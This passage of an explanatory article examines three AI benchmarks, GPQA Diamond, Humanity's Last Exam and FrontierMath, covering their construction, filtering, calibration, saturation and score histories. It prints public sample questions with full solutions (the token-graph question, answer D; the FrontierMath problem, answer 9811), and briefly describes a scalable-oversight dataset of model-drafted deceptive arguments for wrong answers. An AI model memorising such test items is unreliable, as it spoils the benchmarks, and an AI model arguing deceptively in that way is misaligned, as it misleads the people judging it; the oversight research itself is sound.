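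OpenAI's results for its o1 model give some further evidence. OpenAI trained o1 to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares it with GPT-4o, an earlier model that answers more directly:

| Subject | Diamond questions | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 |
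| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 |

Working things out seems to help on at least some Diamond questions. If they only tested recall of obscure facts, it would be odd for o1, which was trained to think longer, to gain so much over GPT-4o, especially in physics, where many problems involve calculation. The comparison isn't clean, since o1 may also have known more than GPT-4o, and the gain in biology amounts to fewer than two questions. It would be more accurate to describe Diamond as a set of hard science questions that need both knowledge and some working out, in unmeasured proportions, than as a test of "reasoning".

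### Five validators per question

Two experts and three non-experts are a lot of people to pay for each question, but too few to classify it reliably. Suppose that half of all skilled outsiders could answer a certain question. Among three of them, the chance that at most one gets it right is

$$(1-0.5)^3 + 3\times0.5\times(1-0.5)^2 = 0.5,$$

so this question would pass Diamond's test for outsiders half the time. Luck can help on the expert side too. Two experts who both guessed would both hit the right option once in 16 attempts. Diamond therefore contains some questions that are easier to search for, or less settled among specialists, than its rules suggest.

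The same luck distorts the human scores. Rein and colleagues chose the Diamond questions partly because the experts had answered them correctly, then calculated the experts' accuracy from the same answers. The resulting 81% is bound to be too high, and the non-experts' 22% on Diamond too low, as Rein and colleagues warn. The 65% and 34% figures don't have this problem because they cover the extended set, but most people use a different set of questions.

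To get an independent figure, OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a press report reprinted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. o1 scored 77.3%, above OpenAI's experts but below the original ones, so how people read its result depended on the baseline. OpenAI's figure is the fairer baseline because nobody had selected the questions based on these experts' answers. However, OpenAI's announcement omits the number of experts and how closely their specialities matched the questions.

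OpenAI says in the announcement that the comparison shows o1 is better at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve", not that it is more capable than a PhD in all respects. This caution is needed because working scientists spend little time answering four-option multiple-choice questions.

### What the four options do

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but the format lets a model compare candidate answers when it might not have been able to produce one itself. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Diamond by removing the options, having models answer in their own words, and using a second model to check whether each response matched the reference answer. This method only suits questions that have a single right answer and are specific enough to answer without the options. Two human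 annotators agreed that 126 Diamond questions qualified.

On that subset, accuracy fell by more than 20% across the models, and the best one scored 60%. Some models also changed places in the ranking. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the 60% is out of date, but the drop shows that part of a Diamond score comes from seeing the options, though not how the model used them. A model that works out an approximate answer and picks the nearest option has solved most of the problem, while one that eliminates options that look odd may have solved very little of it.

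GPQA was designed to stop models from finding the right answer through clues in the options. Other researchers later tried to extend the format to 285 disciplines in SuperGPQA, with help from language models. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right answer from SuperGPQA's options without showing it the questions. It was right 34% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Wrong options that experts write by hand seem to contain fewer clues, but they limit the benchmark to a much smaller size.

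Diamond is small and narrow even by the standards of expert-written tests. Each of its 198 questions is worth about half a percentage point, so modest differences between models can easily be due to chance. Chemistry and physics make up 90% of the questions and biology has only 19, so a model that is weak in biology loses very little. Diamond has no questions on medicine, law, economics or history, so people who call a Diamond score "graduate-level" ability are generalising from three sciences.

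### From 39% to retirement

GPT-4 scored 39%, the highest of the models that Rein and colleagues tested in 2023. This was slightly above the non-experts and far below the experts, as a sandwiching experiment requires. Rein and colleagues didn't use models to choose the questions, so the selection didn't artificially lower GPT-4's score.

Less than a year later, o1 outscored OpenAI's experts. Scores then kept rising for so long that Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) credits GPQA with "remarkable staying power". Epoch AI, a research organisation, and Vals AI, an evaluation company, both run many benchmarks themselves. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* reports the company's final results.

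| Date | Model | Diamond score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% | Rein and colleagues |
| September 2024 | GPT-4o | 50.6% | OpenAI |
| September 2024 | o1 | 77.3% | OpenAI |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.45% | Vals AI |

The scores in the table aren't strictly comparable, because testers use different prompts and settings. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, close to Epoch AI's figure. But in October 2024 Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. A ten-point gap matters in the middle of the table, although it doesn't change the overall trend.

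By 2026 the benchmark was saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to the top for it to separate them. On Vals AI's list of 1 September, the top three models scored 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, a gap of about one and a half questions between first and third. The leader missed about nine questions. When Recchia and colleagues had new experts review Diamond, the experts disagreed with the original authors on seven questions, so it isn't clear that a higher score would reflect better performance.

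Evaluators stopped relying on GPQA at different times. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reported that Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks into a widely used index of model intelligence, replaced three saturated tests early in 2026 but kept GPQA Diamond. In May, Epoch AI called GPQA "clearly saturated". Vals AI has stopped running it on new models. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from the index, calling it "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation that has now been saturated", and added tests in which models carry out long office projects and answer questions about large documents. In the index's next major version, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists GPQA Diamond among its "legacy evaluations".

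OpenAI's experts disagreed with the Diamond answer key about 30% of the time, which might have meant that many of the answers were wrong or arbitrary. Models from several companies now match the key about 95% of the time. Unless they have memorised it, which is possible because the questions have been public since 2023, most of those disagreements were the experts' mistakes.

Saturation is a bigger problem for the research that GPQA was meant to support. Debate is informative only when the debaters disagree, and two models that are each right on 95% of the Diamond questions can give different answers to at most 10% of them, or about 20 questions. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* gets more disagreements by pooling GPQA with SuperGPQA and another hard benchmark, then keeping the 620 cases where its expert models naturally disagree.

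Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 draft a deceptive solution to each Diamond question, arguing for a wrong option. They then asked specialists to make the mistakes subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access, and the specialists rewrote or modified 165 of the 198 drafts. Because the errors are deliberate, researchers can still use these solutions to test whether an oversight method helps human judges spot a false argument, however well the latest models answer the questions.

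## Humanity's Last Exam: keeping only questions that models fail

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions on more than a hundred subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), when the best models already answered more than 90% of MMLU questions correctly. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, organised the project. They and their contributors published the full account in *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

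For GPQA, Rein and colleagues paid people to find out whether each question was hard. HLE's organisers mostly used models instead, rejecting questions that the chosen models could answer. This method, called adversarial filtering, left plenty of room for scores on HLE to improve, but it also makes them harder to interpret.

### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The call for questions went out on 15 September 2024, according to the company IntuitionLabs. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people from 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. Their questions had to be original, unambiguous and hard to look up, with short answers that a grader could check.

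| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Contributors try out questions on the models | More than 70,000 attempts |
| Models fail the question | About 13,000 |
| Experts review and improve it | About 6,000 candidates |
| Organisers and experts approve it | 2,700 public, plus a private set |
| Organisers remove errors and searchable questions | 2,500 public |

In the automatic test, questions with an image went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview. A question with an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass with one model right, since any model can make a lucky guess.

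Models can give different answers to the same question on different runs, so luck affected which questions passed. Suppose that each of six models solves an exact-answer question on 20% of its runs, independently of the others. The chance that all six fail, and the question passes, is $0.8^6$, or about 26%. This is one reason the models used for filtering didn't score zero on the finished exam. When the results came out, Summer Yue of Scale AI also suggested that their few right answers could be due to randomness.

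The reviewers had graduate degrees in the fields they reviewed. In the first round, one to three of them graded each question against a rubric and suggested improvements. In the second round, organisers and trained reviewers chose the final set. Reviewers didn't have to check every solution in full. This is a weakness because models also "fail" a question when the reference answer is wrong.

An early version of the paper *Humanity's Last Exam* reported 3,000 questions. The official results page, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, lists 2,700 public questions after the second review and 2,500 from April 2025. Between those two counts, the organisers removed errors that the public had reported. They also looked for questions that a model answered correctly with web search but wrongly without it, checked those by hand, and removed any that were easy to find online. They replaced some of the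 removed questions with reserve questions.

The private set should help the organisers detect models that do well on the public questions only because developers trained on those questions or tuned their models to them. Scale Labs doesn't currently publish scores on the private set.

The final 2,500 questions lean heavily towards mathematics:

| Subject | Share |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% |
| Biology and medicine | 11% |
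| Computer science and AI | 10% |
| Physics | 9% |
| Humanities and social science | 9% |
| Chemistry | 7% |
| Engineering | 4% |
| Other | 9% |

About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest need an exact answer. About 14% require the model to understand an image. A language model, o3-mini, compares each final answer with the reference answer and accepts different ways of writing the same answer.

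### A question about moving tokens

One published sample question, given here in slightly simpler words, is about a random process on a graph, which is a set of points with lines, called edges, joining some of them. Two tokens, 0 and 1, sit at the two ends of an edge. At each step, one token, chosen at random, moves to a random neighbour of the other token and may land where it already was. For which class of graphs does this process always settle into a single long-run distribution in which every placement of the tokens is equally likely?

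- A. Non-bipartite regular graphs
- B. Connected cubic graphs
- C. Connected graphs
- D. Connected non-bipartite graphs
- E. Connected bipartite graphs

A connected graph has a path between any two points. In a bipartite graph, every point can be coloured black or white so that each edge joins a black point to a white one. In a regular graph, all points have the same number of neighbours, and in a cubic graph that number is three.

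If all placements are equally likely at one step, they are equally likely at the next, because every move is as likely as its reverse. Suppose token 0 stays at a point with $d$ neighbours. Token 1 then moves from neighbour $v$ to neighbour $w$ with probability $\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{1}{d}$, and from $w$ to $v$ with the same probability. This is true of any graph, regular or not.

The distribution must also be unique, so the tokens have to be able to get from any placement to any other. They can't if the graph is disconnected. That rules out A, because two separate triangles form a regular, non-bipartite graph. They also can't if the graph is bipartite. If token 0 starts on black, it stays on black, because token 1 is on white and token 0 always moves to a neighbour of token 1. That rules out E, and also B and C, since some connected graphs and some connected cubic graphs are bipartite (the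 corners and edges of a cube, for example).

This leaves D. A connected graph that isn't bipartite contains a loop with an odd number of edges. If the tokens leapfrog once around this loop, they end up swapped, so they can reach every placement. Their movement also isn't periodic, because a token sometimes stays where it is.

Option A is a tempting wrong answer. An ordinary random walk on a connected graph visits all points equally often in the long run only if the graph is regular, and someone who remembers that result may choose A without working through the process in the question.

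Another sample question is how many paired tendons a certain small bone in a hummingbird supports. Reasoning doesn't help much here, because a person needs to have dissected the bird or read something by someone who has. An HLE score combines both kinds of question in a single percentage.

### What filtering does to a percentage

A model that can answer 90% of the questions experts might ask in some field will score close to zero on an exam made only of questions it has just failed, and so will a model that can answer only 10%. The low scores that HLE's filter models got at release are therefore weak evidence of how much they knew.

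A milder filter shows the effect in numbers. CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) left out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, and in October it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the other 40. If GPT-6 Astra can also solve those 30, its score on the full set would be

$$\frac{30+0.72\times40}{70}\approx84\%.$$

Nobody can do this sum for HLE, because the questions that models answered correctly never went into the dataset.

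Filtering can even push scores below chance. HLE has about 600 multiple-choice questions. With five options each, guessing on those alone would yield about 120 right answers, or 4.8% of the whole exam (slightly less in practice, since some questions have more options). GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6%. The organisers had selected questions on which these models picked the wrong option, so the models scored below chance on the exam even though they weren't worse than chance at academic questions in general.

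HLE's difficulty is also relative to a handful of models from 2024. The filter could admit a question that specialists found routine if those models failed it, and it excluded a very hard question if one of them happened to answer correctly. A newer model with different gaps in its knowledge has an advantage over the filter models even if its overall knowledge is no greater.

The questions are also not a random sample of any field. Contributors wrote about what they knew, looked for questions that models would get wrong, and needed answers short enough to mark automatically. A score therefore doesn't measure the share of expert knowledge that a model has, and a rise from 25% to 50% doesn't mean that its knowledge has doubled. HLE is better suited to comparing models, particularly those that weren't used to filter the questions.

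### Why the organisers accepted low scores by design

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* acknowledges that the low scores are "partially by design". It mainly argues that saturated benchmarks can no longer measure progress precisely, so researchers and policymakers need harder questions as a common reference point. The organisers also chose not to filter as strictly as they could have, leaving in some questions that models later answered correctly. They warn that small changes in scores near zero aren't strong evidence of progress.

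This is a good defence of HLE as a way to tell strong models apart. It works less well for the organisers' other claim, that HLE reveals a marked gap between models and human experts. The organisers included only questions that models failed, so some gap was inevitable. Unlike Rein and colleagues, they also don't report human scores. A fair human score would be hard to get, since no one is an expert in a hundred subjects.

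"Humanity's Last Exam" says that high accuracy on the benchmark would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers and a command of the latest science. It wouldn't be enough, the paper adds, to show that a model can do research on its own or has general intelligence. Researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking and work on problems whose answers nobody knows, and the benchmark doesn't test either.

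### Confident and wrong

Each model also has to state how confident it is in its answer, from 0% to 100%. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about half the time when it states 50%. To measure calibration error, evaluators sort the answers by stated confidence and divide them into groups. If group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, with average confidence $\text{conf}_b$ and accuracy $\text{acc}_b$, the root mean square calibration error is

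$$\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\right)^2}.$$

A model that always states 90% and is right 10% of the time has an error of 80 percentage points. If it always stated 10%, its error would be zero, so a model can do badly on the exam and still be well calibrated. The models in the *Nature* paper were not:

| Model | Used as a filter | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
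| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 89 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 88 |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 83 |
| DeepSeek R1 (text-only questions) | No | 8.5% | 73 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | No | 7.8% | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 21.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5 | No | 25.3% | 50 |

Scale Labs calls the early results strong evidence that models make things up. For the four filter models, the results are partly an effect of keeping only questions those models failed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers, each with 90% confidence, and gets 900 right. If someone builds a benchmark from the 100 questions it missed, the model will show 90% confidence and 0% accuracy on that benchmark.

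Selection can't easily explain all of the overconfidence, though. DeepSeek R1 wasn't one of the filter models and still had an error of 73, although it may well have shared many of their mistakes. The marking adds another small distortion, because o3-mini is instructed to record a confidence of 100% when a model doesn't state one.

Calibration has improved since then, but unevenly. On Scale Labs' latest table, the models in second and third place have almost identical accuracy, at 46.50% and 46.44%, yet their calibration errors are 20 and 51. The better calibrated model is much more useful to someone who can't check the answers, because its stated confidence gives some warning of which answers are likely to be wrong.

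### From single digits to more than half

Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would score above 50% by the end of 2025. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, scored about 25%. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* listed Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5% (with an older model, Opus 4.8, as a fallback), just ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%. Those scores are based on one answer to each of the 2,158 text-only questions.

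Scale Labs uses all 2,500 questions. The highest score it had recorded by autumn 2026 was 54.8%, plus or minus 1.9 points, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 46.1%. Scale Labs counts one model as better than another only if their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. By that rule, the leader is ahead of every other model, and the next five, with scores from 44.3% to 46.5%, tie for second.

These scores come from models running without tools. With web search, a model can look up a fact it never learned, so its result also depends on how well it searches. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* exists because Scale AI's official leaderboard excludes systems that use tools. Other lists are less clear about the difference. In May 2026, LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* named Claude Mythos Preview the leader with 64.7% but didn't specify whether the model had tools, so the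 figure can't yet be placed in the same series as the 55.5%.

### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

As models improve, errors in the answer key will eventually stop their scores from rising, a limit the organisers call the noise ceiling. They created HLE-Rolling, a version they keep updating, for researchers to move to. IntuitionLabs dates its launch to October 2025. For the version of 17 September 2026, the organisers drew on a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. According to Scale Labs, they also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set.

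Researchers who use HLE-Rolling need to report which version they ran. If the organisers swap easy questions for harder ones, a model's score can fall between versions even though the model hasn't changed. Each swap also makes some private questions public, which leaves fewer private questions for detecting models that have trained on the public set.

HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions, half labelled reasoning and half knowledge, and is unrelated to GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis replaced the original HLE with HLE-Diamond in its intelligence index on 27 October 2026, and credits the new set to the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The announcement doesn't explain how the questions were chosen or labelled, and the organisers don't appear to have published their criteria. Artificial Analysis gives each model one attempt per question, without tools, and uses a language model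 to check the answers.

| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

Claude Opus 5.5's slightly higher overall score comes entirely from the knowledge questions, since the two models tie on reasoning. With 500 questions in each half, the standard error of each score is about two points, so an eight-point gap is probably not due to chance.

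Comparing the two columns is riskier. Both models do better on the reasoning half, but that doesn't mean they are better at reasoning than at remembering facts, because nobody has shown that the two halves are equally hard. The filter may even have made them unequal. It kept questions that models from 2024 failed, and developers have since worked hard on training models to reason. That training helps less with questions that depend on facts a model has never read, such as details about hummingbird tendons.

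The meaning of the labels is also unclear. The token question seems to test reasoning, but it also requires knowing what a bipartite graph is, and a model trained on a textbook that describes the same process could recall the answer. Without a published labelling rule, outsiders can't tell how the organisers would label such a question, or how much of the 78% comes from reasoning.

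## FrontierMath: unpublished problems with answers a program can check

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, nearly all of which Epoch AI keeps secret. As with Humanity's Last Exam, the answers must be short enough to mark automatically. FrontierMath also aims for answers that nobody could reach without doing the mathematics, so that a correct answer is evidence of mathematical ability.

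### The rules for a problem

Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), in *FrontierMath*, introduced the benchmark with problems from more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. Each one has to meet four conditions:

- It is new and unpublished, so a model can't have read the solution.
- Its answer is a definite object, such as an exact integer, a matrix or a symbolic expression, which a program can compare with the known solution.
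- Anyone who skips the mathematics has less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer.
- Other mathematicians have checked it for mistakes, ambiguities and shortcuts, and have assessed its difficulty.

The rule about guessing makes repeated attempts informative. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5, given 32 attempts at every problem, solved 29% in a single run and 46% at least once. On four-option questions like GPQA's, the at-least-once score would be worthless, because random guessing would pick the right option at least once in 32 attempts with probability $1-0.75^{32}$, or 99.99%.

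Epoch AI sorts the problems into four tiers. Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, there are now 295 problems in the first three tiers and 43 in Tier 4. Twelve are public, and scores normally cover only the private ones. A model can run Python code while it works, and it submits its answer as a small program that returns the required object. For each problem, it gets one point or none and can use at most a million tokens.

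### A problem whose answer is 9811

One of the public problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* defines a sequence that starts 0, 1, 2, 3. Every later term is a weighted sum of the four before it:

$$a_n = w_1a_{n-1} + w_2a_{n-2} + w_3a_{n-3} + w_4a_{n-4}.$$

The weights are $w_1=198130309625$, $w_2=354973292077$, $w_3=-427761277677$ and $w_4=370639957$.

The question uses $p$-adic distance, in which two whole numbers are close if their difference is divisible by a high power of the prime $p$. With $p=5$, 0 and 625 are close, but 0 and 1 are not. The problem is to find the smallest prime $p$ that leaves remainder 4 when divided by 7 and makes the sequence continuous. Continuous here means that two terms are as close as required whenever their positions are close enough.

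The solution goes as follows:

1. The term in position $n$ is a combination of the $n$th powers of four fixed numbers, the roots of the polynomial $x^4-w_1x^3-w_2x^2-w_3x-w_4$. So the solver needs to know when $\alpha^n$ is continuous in $n$ for a root $\alpha$.
2. It is continuous when $\alpha$ leaves remainder 1 on division by $p$. Take $p=5$ again. The positions 0 and 625 are close, and so are $6^0$ and $6^{625}$, since 3,125 divides their difference. But $2^0$ leaves remainder 1 and $2^{625}$ leaves remainder 2, so those two are not close at all.
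3. If all four roots leave remainder 1 (in a sense that also covers roots that aren't whole numbers), the polynomial must equal $(x-1)^4=x^4-4x^3+6x^2-4x+1$ once multiples of $p$ are ignored.
4. Comparing the constant terms shows that $p$ divides $w_4+1=370639958=2\times13\times1453\times9811$. Comparing the $x^3$ terms shows that $p$ divides $w_1-4=198130309621=37\times673\times811\times9811$. The only prime in both lists is 9811. It makes the other coefficients match too, and it leaves remainder 4 on division by 7.

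The argument so far proves only that remainder 1 is enough for continuity, so a complete solution also has to show that no smaller prime works. The marking program does not check that part. A model could guess that the author picked the coefficients so that the polynomial becomes $(x-1)^4$, get 9811 from a one-line greatest common divisor calculation, and submit it without proving anything.

That would still take a good deal of mathematical knowledge. A blind guess would almost certainly fail. About 200 primes up to 9811 leave remainder 4 when divided by 7, so even someone who knew the answer's rough size would have about a 0.5% chance of guessing it.

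### Right answers without proofs

The main criticism of numerical answers is that a model can find them by heuristics, meaning plausible reasoning that it doesn't justify, whereas research mathematicians have to produce proofs. Problems with numerical answers may also favour calculation over new ideas.

Another public problem shows how far the makers can go to prevent this. For a prime $p$, the order of 2 is the smallest number of 2s whose product leaves remainder 1 when divided by $p$. Apart from a technical adjustment, the problem asks for the share of primes, to seven decimal places, for which the order of 2 is greater than the order of 3. Estimating this share by testing primes and counting would take about 25 trillion of them to get the standard error down to $10^{-7}$, if primes behaved like a random sample. The obvious theoretical estimate, which treats certain conditions as independent,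 is almost right but gives the wrong digits without corrections connected with the primes 2 and 3.

Crude heuristics fail on this problem, but better ones might work. Much of Epoch AI's solution consists of bounds proving that finitely many terms give an accurate enough answer. A model that had found the right formula could skip the bounds and add terms until the first seven digits stopped changing.

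Besiroglu and colleagues answer the criticism by saying that reviewers check each problem for shortcuts. Another reply is that finding the right answer is often a large part of the work, and mathematicians use heuristics for it all the time. Grading written proofs instead would also take more work. First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, needs about thirty experts to grade the proofs. In its October results, First Proof (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had answered 7 of 10 problems correctly, and that a more expensive system built on it had answered 9.

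The First Proof results are strong evidence that today's best models can do more than produce answers. A FrontierMath score by itself shows only how well a model finds correct answers to hard, well-defined problems. Finding out whether a model can prove things requires a test that grades proofs.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI paid for the benchmark, although keeping the problems secret is supposed to give every developer the same chance. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems and can see all of them, along with the solutions to all but 50. Epoch AI can test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else.

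Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know this. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, and received it only after the benchmark's launch, shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch AI's disclosure didn't say who owned the problems or who could see them. Epoch AI has since conceded that the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and that it should have done so more systematically.

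The worry is that OpenAI, unlike other companies, could train models on the solutions or, more subtly, try several training methods and keep whichever did best on these problems.

A holdout set, a part of the benchmark that the developer can't see, is a good check on the first possibility. If a model had memorised solutions, it should do better on the problems its developer had. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives figures for GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs:

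| Tier 4 problems | Number | Solved by GPT-5 Pro | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has the problems and solutions | 28 | 3 | 11% |
| Epoch AI withholds both | 20 | 5 | 25% |

Memorisation would produce a difference in the opposite direction. But eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage, since chance alone would put three or four of them in the withheld group.

A holdout is much worse at detecting the subtler advantage. If OpenAI found training methods that suit FrontierMath's style by using the problems it had access to, its models would also improve on the withheld problems, and their scores on the two groups would look alike. Results from other companies help more. Anthropic had no such access, and its models led the benchmark for part of 2026.

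### From 2% to 98%

In November 2024, none of the six models that Besiroglu and colleagues tested solved more than 2% of the problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives Epoch AI's results from June 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a table from September 2026.

| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
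| November 2024 | Best of six | 2% or less | – | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 29% | – | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | About 75% | The Decoder |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | The Decoder |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 83.0% | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 87.8% | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6% | OpenAI |

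The 2026 scores are for a corrected version, which Epoch AI released that June after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Scores can also depend on who runs the test. OpenAI and Epoch AI got different results for o3 and o3-mini. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggested that OpenAI may have used a better set-up, more computing power or a different selection of problems.

A score can rise because models solve new problems or because they more reliably solve problems they could sometimes solve already. In October 2025, Epoch AI counted every Tier 1–3 problem that any model had ever solved in any run. The total was 165 out of 290, or 57%, and Epoch AI guessed that rerunning the same models would never raise it past 70%. Claude Fable 5 scored 87%, well above that limit, so better reliability can't explain the whole rise. Some of the difference may come from the corrections, since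 no model could get credit for a right answer while the answer key was wrong. I'd be surprised if the corrections explained most of the difference, given how much Tier 4 scores rose among models tested on the corrected version.

GPT-6 Astra's score is also relevant to the dispute about access. It solved 40 of the 41 private Tier 4 problems (97.6%). Epoch AI removed seven problems from Tier 4 when it corrected the benchmark, so at least 13 of the 20 withheld problems remain. If Epoch AI still withholds them, GPT-6 Astra solved at least 12 problems that OpenAI had never seen.

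### When a benchmark stops separating models

According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-6 Astra "saturates" Tier 4. This is right in the sense that a better model could solve only one more problem. But the other models' scores in OpenAI's table are still far apart.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation by two conditions: the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable, and they are close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. To measure this, they take the best score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$ on a benchmark with $n$ items and calculate

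$$S=\exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right],\qquad SE=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt n}}.$$

The index is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call 0.7 or more high saturation and 0.9 or more very high. Applying the formula to the scores in OpenAI's table gives:

| Benchmark | Items | Best | Fifth best | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
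| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 96.0% | 93.7% | 0.93 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 41 | 97.6% | 73.2% | 0.18 |

The best scores are almost the same, yet GPQA Diamond can hardly separate these models and Tier 4 still can.

The index is odd in two ways. An ordinary standard error would divide by $n$, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by $\sqrt n$ so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate their analysis. This treats GPQA Diamond's 198 questions as if there were only 14. The formula also omits the second condition, closeness to the ceiling, so FrontierMath would have had an index of about 0.7 or more at its launch, because all the models scored between 0% and 2%.

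Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, most of them from developers' reports and widely cited papers. The benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, coding, factuality, long documents, several languages and tasks for AI agents. The newest was a month old and the oldest more than nine years. Twenty-nine had high or very high saturation. The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those over five, but this trend wasn't statistically significant. Multiple-choice benchmarks were no more saturated than open-ended ones. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula gives the same gap between models more weight when $n$ is larger.

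They had expected public benchmarks to saturate faster than private ones, but found no meaningful difference. They conclude that benchmark makers shouldn't rely on secrecy alone to keep a test useful. The evidence for this is thin, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to detect any but a very large difference.

FrontierMath's problems were secret, yet models went from solving almost none of them to almost all in under two years. Secrecy makes memorised answers a less likely explanation for rising scores, but it can't stop models from getting better at mathematics. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that saturation can be good news, because if the benchmark was valid, models have learned to do the task.

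### Problems that nobody has solved

Now that models can solve nearly all of FrontierMath's problems, Epoch AI has turned to problems that no mathematician has solved. Models can't have memorised solutions to these problems, but evaluators have no answer key, so they need another way to recognise a correct solution.

One approach is to ask for objects that are hard to find but easy to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement for its Open Problems collection gives the example of a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular symmetry group, $M_{23}$. A computer can quickly test a proposed polynomial, but mathematicians had no method for finding one. The first AI solution to a problem in the collection, reported in Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*, settled a conjecture that two mathematicians had published in 2019 but failed to prove. The problem was in the lowest of four categories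 of importance, "moderately interesting".

This approach excludes most of mathematics, where people want a proof of a general statement. A program also can't confirm that an object doesn't exist. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind. Epoch AI removes problems once someone solves them and doesn't give models a percentage score. It owns this collection, though as of July 2026 OpenAI was the only company to have bought access to the checking programs.

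FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released in September 2026, marks proofs instead. Its problems come from the many hundreds that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing them, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 that were still open. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof (Adamczewski and Bloom, *FrontierMath Erdős*). A separate program checks that the model has proved exactly the right statement and hasn't added assumptions.

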